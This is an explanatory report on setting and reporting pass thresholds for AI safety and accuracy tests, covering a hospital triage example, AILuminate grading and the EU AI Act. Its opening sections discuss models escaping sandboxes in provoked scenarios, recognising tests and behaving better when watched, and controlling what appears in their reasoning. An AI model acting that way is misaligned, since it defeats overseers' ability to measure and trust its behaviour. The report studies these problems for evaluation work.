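Mythos 5 did the wrong thing in 39% of these scenarios but gave harmless responses to 97% of harmful requests. The scenarios were designed to provoke this behavior, so 39% isn't an estimate of how often it would escape in ordinary use. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is too large to be due to chance. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 differ by only about four scenarios in 1,800, so the test doesn't show which is better.

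### Models that recognise a test

A model could also have improved on the sandbox test because it realised it was being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of the prompts in a safety test as tests and always behaves well on those. If its overall failure rate is 0.5%, all the failures come from the remaining 10% of prompts, where it fails 5% of the time. If users' requests don't look like tests, the model would fail on 5% of them, ten times the measured rate. Adding more prompts of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model would recognise most of those too.

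Recognition could explain the whole fall from 21% for Mythos 5.1 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 only if the newer model held back in about 85% of the scenarios where it would otherwise have escaped. This assumes that Mythos 5.1 never held back for the same reason. That high a share seems unlikely, but the published rates don't rule it out. A smaller effect combined with a real improvement would produce the same figures.

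Anthropic has seen signs for some time that its models recognize tests. In 2025, it noted a slight increase in how often Opus 4.1 seemed to suspect a test, but only in scenarios that gave obvious clues. Opus 4.6 voiced suspicion less often than Opus 4.5, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it, according to the model's card as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Counting how often a model voices suspicion therefore gives only a minimum for how often it recognizes a test. The count may become even less useful, because Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 unusually able to control what appears in its written reasoning.

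The evidence that models recognise tests is stronger than the evidence about how much this changes what they do. thezvi agreed with Anthropic that recognition was not yet distorting Opus 4.6's results much, but predicted that later models would get better at recognising tests and mention it less. Anthropic's risk assessment lists as a limitation that recognition may be more common than the company believes.

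Researchers can check whether a model behaves better because it suspects a test by inhibiting the internal activity associated with that suspicion and seeing whether its behavior gets worse. They can also make tests more realistic, or compare test results with what monitoring finds in actual use. If a model does something harmful in 0.1% of realistic tests but monitors find it in 1% of comparable real tasks, the tests underestimate the rate of harm by at least a factor of ten.

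### Regression checks and minimum conditions

Despite these weaknesses, refusal tests are useful for detecting when a new model is worse than the last one. Anthropic's test showed that Fable 5.1 handled requests about illegal substances less well than earlier models did. Through other tests and reviews, Anthropic also found that the model sometimes treated self-harm as an effective way of coping. It changed the claude.ai system prompt before launch, which partly corrected this. Reviewers might have noticed these problems without a standard test, but they would have had more trouble telling whether a problem was new.

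A saturated test can still reveal regressions, even if it represents real use imperfectly, provided that the old and new models take the same test under the same conditions. If a model that used to score 100% begins to fail 1% of the time, 300 prompts have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. The chance falls to 26% if the new failure rate is 0.1%, so detecting a small regression on a serious subject requires a larger test.

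Refusal tests also work as a minimum condition for release. A model that helps with a fifth of plainly harmful requests isn't ready for the public, and a developer can find this out cheaply before paying for 74 hours of expert attacks. As with any lenient test, failing matters much more than passing. The minimum should also cover benign requests, or a model that refuses too much could meet it.

Such checks are less informative when a developer deliberately loosens its safeguards. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2's classifiers block about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's did in early testing, while Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before. Fable 5.1's classifiers had already saturated Anthropic's test of how many harmful cybersecurity requests they flag. If the new classifiers also saturated this test, that would show they still catch the obvious cases, but not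 whether they miss subtler ones that the stricter version blocked. An earlier Anthropic card lists separate sets of higher-difficulty harmful and benign requests, and a harder set like those would test this better.

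## Choosing and reporting a cut score for an AI system

An organisation that has to accept or reject an AI system can choose and report a cut score in six steps. It states the decision, describes the borderline system, estimates the harm each of the two possible errors would do, fixes the cut score before seeing results, runs the test on systems that should fail, and reports the outcome. The example of an invented hospital shows how the steps fit together.

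### The decision and the borderline system

The hospital is considering an AI system that would sort referral letters into urgent and routine. Nurses do this now. They receive 1,400 urgent letters a year and wrongly mark about 1% of them, or 14, as routine. The system would save £60,000 a year in nurses' time.

The hospital is deciding whether to let the system sort letters for a year with nobody checking. If nurses were going to reread every letter the system marked as routine, the hospital could accept a much weaker one.

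In this case the costs determine the borderline system, although a panel could also describe it. The hospital estimates that each delayed urgent patient costs £30,000 in harm and extra treatment, so the savings would cover two more delays a year. The borderline system misses 16 of 1,400 urgent letters, or 1.14%, because with any more misses the extra delays would cost more than the system saves.

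### The cost of each error

If a system as good as the nurses fails the test, the hospital loses £60,000 in savings. This is the cost of a false fail, Cf.

If an inadequate system passes and misses 4% of urgent letters, it misses 56 a year instead of 14. The 42 extra delays cost £1.26 million. Subtracting the £60,000 saved leaves £1.2 million as the cost of a false pass, Cp.

Let q be the probability, given the test result, that the system is inadequate. Passing it has an expected cost of q × Cp, and failing it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × Cf. Passing is cheaper when

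q × Cp < (1 − q) × Cf

which rearranges to

q < Cf / (Cf + Cp)

Here a false pass is 20 times as bad as a false fail, so the limit is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The limit would be 50% if the two errors were equally bad, and about 1% if a false pass were 100 times as bad.

### From the cost limit to a cut score

The hospital tests systems on 300 urgent letters. Suppose that earlier trials suggest the systems on the market fall into two equal groups, one that misses 1% of urgent letters and one that misses 4%. If a system misses k letters, the likelihood ratio in favour of its being inadequate is

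(0.04 / 0.01)ᵏ × (0.96 / 0.99)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

For four misses this is 0.028, which gives a 2.8% chance that the system is inadequate.

| Urgent letters missed | Chance of being inadequate if half of systems are | If four in five are |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 2.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 32% |
| 6 | 33% | 66% |
| 7 | 67% | 89% |

With a limit of 4.8%, the hospital can accept at most four misses, so the cut score is 296 out of 300 (98.7%). If four in five systems on the market were inadequate, the hospital could accept only three misses.

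The limit applies to a system that only just passes. If the hospital accepted up to six misses, a system that missed exactly six letters would have a 33% chance of being inadequate, which is over the limit, even though only about 4% of all the systems that passed would be inadequate.

With four misses allowed, 18% of systems as good as the nurses would fail, and 0.7% of those that miss 4% of urgent letters would pass. This choice of cut score depends heavily on the assumption that there are only two groups of systems. A system that misses 2% is also inadequate, and it would pass 28% of the time. If the market were split equally between systems that miss 1%, 2% and 4%, the same comparison of expected costs would allow only one miss. Then 300 letters would be too few, because most systems as good as the nurses would fail.

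*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses weighting errors by their relative importance when testing a system that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. It points out that it is ethically controversial to assume that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service.

It is hard to say how bad a false pass is compared with a false fail, but choosing a cut score implies an answer even if nobody states one. A hospital that accepts six misses is treating a false pass as at most about twice as bad as a false fail. The ratio doesn't have to be exact. In the two-group example, any ratio between about 9 and 35 leads to the same cut score.

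### Systems that ought to fail

The hospital records the cut score and its reasons before anyone runs the candidate system. It then tries the test on three systems it already knows are inadequate. A simple keyword search misses 41 urgent letters, and an older product the nurses had stopped using misses 13, so both fail. But a rule that marks every letter as urgent gets a perfect score because it misses none.

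The hospital therefore adds 700 routine letters to the test and requires a system to mark no more than 70 of them as urgent. It can still change the test fairly because it hasn't seen the candidate's results. Three systems are too few to estimate how often inadequate systems pass, but one inadequate system passing is enough to reveal a gap in the test.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a similar gap in a real case. The makers of a skin cancer app claimed 99.8% accuracy, but melanoma is so rare in the general population that a system which never detected it could score about as well. If 2 in every 1,000 moles are melanomas, for example, that system would be right 99.8% of the time.

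The hospital now tests the candidate system. It marks 38 routine letters as urgent, which is acceptable, but it misses five urgent ones, one more than the limit, and so fails. There is about a 10% chance that it is inadequate. The expected cost of passing it is about £126,000, compared with £54,000 for failing it.

The plan could have included a second batch of 300 letters if the candidate narrowly failed on the first. The cost rule allows ten misses on 600 letters, so the candidate would pass if it missed no more than five of the new ones. A nurse-level system would do this about 92% of the time.

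### Other ways to anchor the number

Many organisations can't estimate costs this closely and take the number from somewhere else.

| Anchor | Example | When the cut score moves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute failure limit | At most 0.1% harmful responses | When someone revises it | The number can be hard to justify or measure |
| Human performance | As accurate as the average nurse | When people get better or worse | People differ widely |
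| Reference system | At most 1.5 times the failures of another system | When the reference changes | The reference may itself be inadequate |
| Developer's claim | Within three points of the claimed level | When the developer changes the claim | It rewards low claims |

Human performance seems the most natural reference point for a cut score, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether it should mean the average person or the best one. They argue that the answer depends on the system's role. A melanoma detector that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should do better than dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner could be less accurate.

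That is reasonable only if general practitioners still make an independent judgment. If they stop referring patients whenever the system finds nothing, the system has in effect replaced their judgment.

### A relative grade from AILuminate

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, a non-profit association with members from industry and academia. Its official test has 12,000 prompts per language, covering 12 kinds of hazard. Several language models judge whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules. In June 2026 MLCommons still listed the safety benchmark as version 1.0, with five grades.

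| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of all responses |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

According to the benchmark's technical paper, *AILuminate* (2025), MLCommons takes the two safest systems with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. This reference is expected to improve over time and raise the standard for everyone.

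A system's grade can therefore fall even when its behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose 0.9% of its responses are violations. Its grade is Very Good when the reference rate is 2%, but drops to Good at 1%, Fair at 0.5% and Poor at 0.3%.

The published grades show how easily this could happen. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades the small open model Gemma 2 9b Very Good in English. Since the reference is the second-safest small open system, Gemma must have had at most half as many violations as that system. If another small open system matched Gemma, the reference rate would fall by at least half. Gemma would then drop to Good, and a system that used to match the reference would drop from Good to Fair or Poor.

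Gemma's grade is only Good in the French results that MLCommons published. Gemma may behave worse in French, or the other small open systems may be closer to it in that language. The grade alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

A relative grade is also a weak basis for a minimum standard. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes Good as the "minimum acceptable level of safety" given the state of the art. But if every small open system were dangerous, a system with 1.4 times the reference rate would still get a Good. MLCommons does warn that a good grade means risk similar to or lower than that of the reference models, not freedom from risk.

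The absolute limit for Excellent avoids this problem but depends more on accurate marking. MLCommons designed its judges to miss few violations, even though this meant wrongly flagging many safe responses. If they wrongly flag 0.5% of responses, even a system with no violations can't be rated Excellent.

False flags compress the other grades towards the middle. The same bias in the reference score protects these grades only partly, although the paper argues that it largely protects them. Suppose the true rate is 0.4% for a system and 1% for the reference, which gives a ratio of 0.4 and a grade of Very Good. If false flags add 0.5 percentage points to both rates, the ratio becomes 0.9 / 1.5, or 0.6, and the grade falls to Good. A system with a true rate of 3% would rise from Poor to Fair.

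MLCommons included OLMo, an older model with less safety training, as a control that ought to do badly, and it got a Poor. That is good evidence that the benchmark can detect weak safety training. But the benchmark wouldn't detect a chatbot that treats every prompt as hazardous, and MLCommons acknowledges that a system could avoid all hazardous responses while producing nothing useful.

### The EU AI Act's "appropriate level"

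The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components in products, to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". Recital 74 in the Act's preamble ties that level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, but neither the law nor its preamble gives a number.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the EU has delayed its deadline for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for regulated products. The Commission said it wanted standards and guidelines ready first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

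Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect those standards to cover how developers choose, measure and document accuracy, but to leave the acceptable level to developers and, ultimately, to enforcement agencies. Most developers may also assess their own compliance. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance guide, *Article 15*, likewise treats whether a developer has documented a system's accuracy as a yes-or-no question, but whether the threshold suits the intended use as a matter of judgment.

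Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues list further questions that the law leaves open, including whether a system has to score above the threshold for every relevant group of people. A melanoma detector that finds 95% of cancers overall might find only 80% of those on dark skin, so it would pass a 90% threshold for the whole population but fail if it had to meet that threshold for each group. Another open question is how much of the uncertainty interval has to be above the threshold.

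They conclude that uniform thresholds can't work across such varied uses. That seems right for the Act as a whole, but regulators could still set a threshold for one use, such as melanoma detection in general practice.

How the standards are written has also been criticized. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness in November.

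#### A floor combined with a claimed level

The Act requires developers to declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose using a developer's claim in this way to set the pass rate for robustness, which measures how well a system withstands attacks and misleading inputs:

cut score = max(floor, claimed level − δ)

The floor comes from a published benchmark, or from an official standard once one exists. δ is the largest drop below the claimed level that the developer declares tolerable. For example, the floor might be 80%, δ 3 points, and a system's measured pass rate 85%.

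| Developer's claim | Cut score | Result for a system at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | Fail |
| 88% | 85% | Pass |
| 78% | 80% | Pass |
| 50% | 80% | Pass |

The system is the same in every row, but a developer who makes an ambitious claim fails, while one who claims 50% only has to reach the floor. Paul and Nandy also check that the cut score is at least as high as the floor, but this doesn't help with low claims because the formula never produces a number below the floor. The check would only catch a cut score that someone had entered by hand.

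The formula is better at detecting decline. In one of Paul and Nandy's case studies, the share of a chatbot's answers that contained made-up information rose from 3.2% to 7.1% as its operator rebuilt the collection of documents it searched. If the operator had claimed that 96.8% of answers were sound and set δ at 2 points, the later figure of 92.9% would have been below the cut score of 94.8%. But if the operator had claimed only 90%, the chatbot would have passed throughout, as long as the floor was no higher than 92.9%.

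The floor therefore has to be high enough to be acceptable on its own. Without an official standard, the developer would choose the benchmark that the floor comes from. Paul and Nandy require developers to record the floor, the claim and δ with their sources, so that an assessor can challenge them. The record makes a low floor visible, but someone still has to reject it.

### What to report

A reader who disagrees with the cut score should be able to apply a different one. That requires at least five things in the report, shown here with the hospital's entries:

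- The full distribution of scores. The hospital's letters are either right or wrong, so it publishes the result for each letter, without the patient's details, and for every system it tested, including the three that ought to have failed. For work marked on a scale, a developer would publish how many tasks received each mark.
- Results at several cut scores. The candidate fails if the hospital allows three or four missed urgent letters and passes if it allows five or six.
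- Intervals. The candidate missed 5 of 300 urgent letters, or 1.7%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 3.8%. That includes the nurses' rate of 1% but also rates that would do serious harm.
- Failures by severity. Two of the five missed letters described possible cancer, and the other three patients would have waited a few weeks longer without lasting harm. The 38 routine letters marked as urgent belong in a separate count.
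- The reason for the cut score. This includes the decision, the borderline system, the two costs, the assumptions about other systems on the market, who chose the number and when, and any later change.

The report should also identify what the hospital tested. MLCommons requires anyone who quotes an AILuminate grade to state the system, the language, the benchmark version and the date they retrieved the result. It counts a chatbot with a new system prompt as a different system, so the hospital would need to repeat its test if the supplier changed the prompt.
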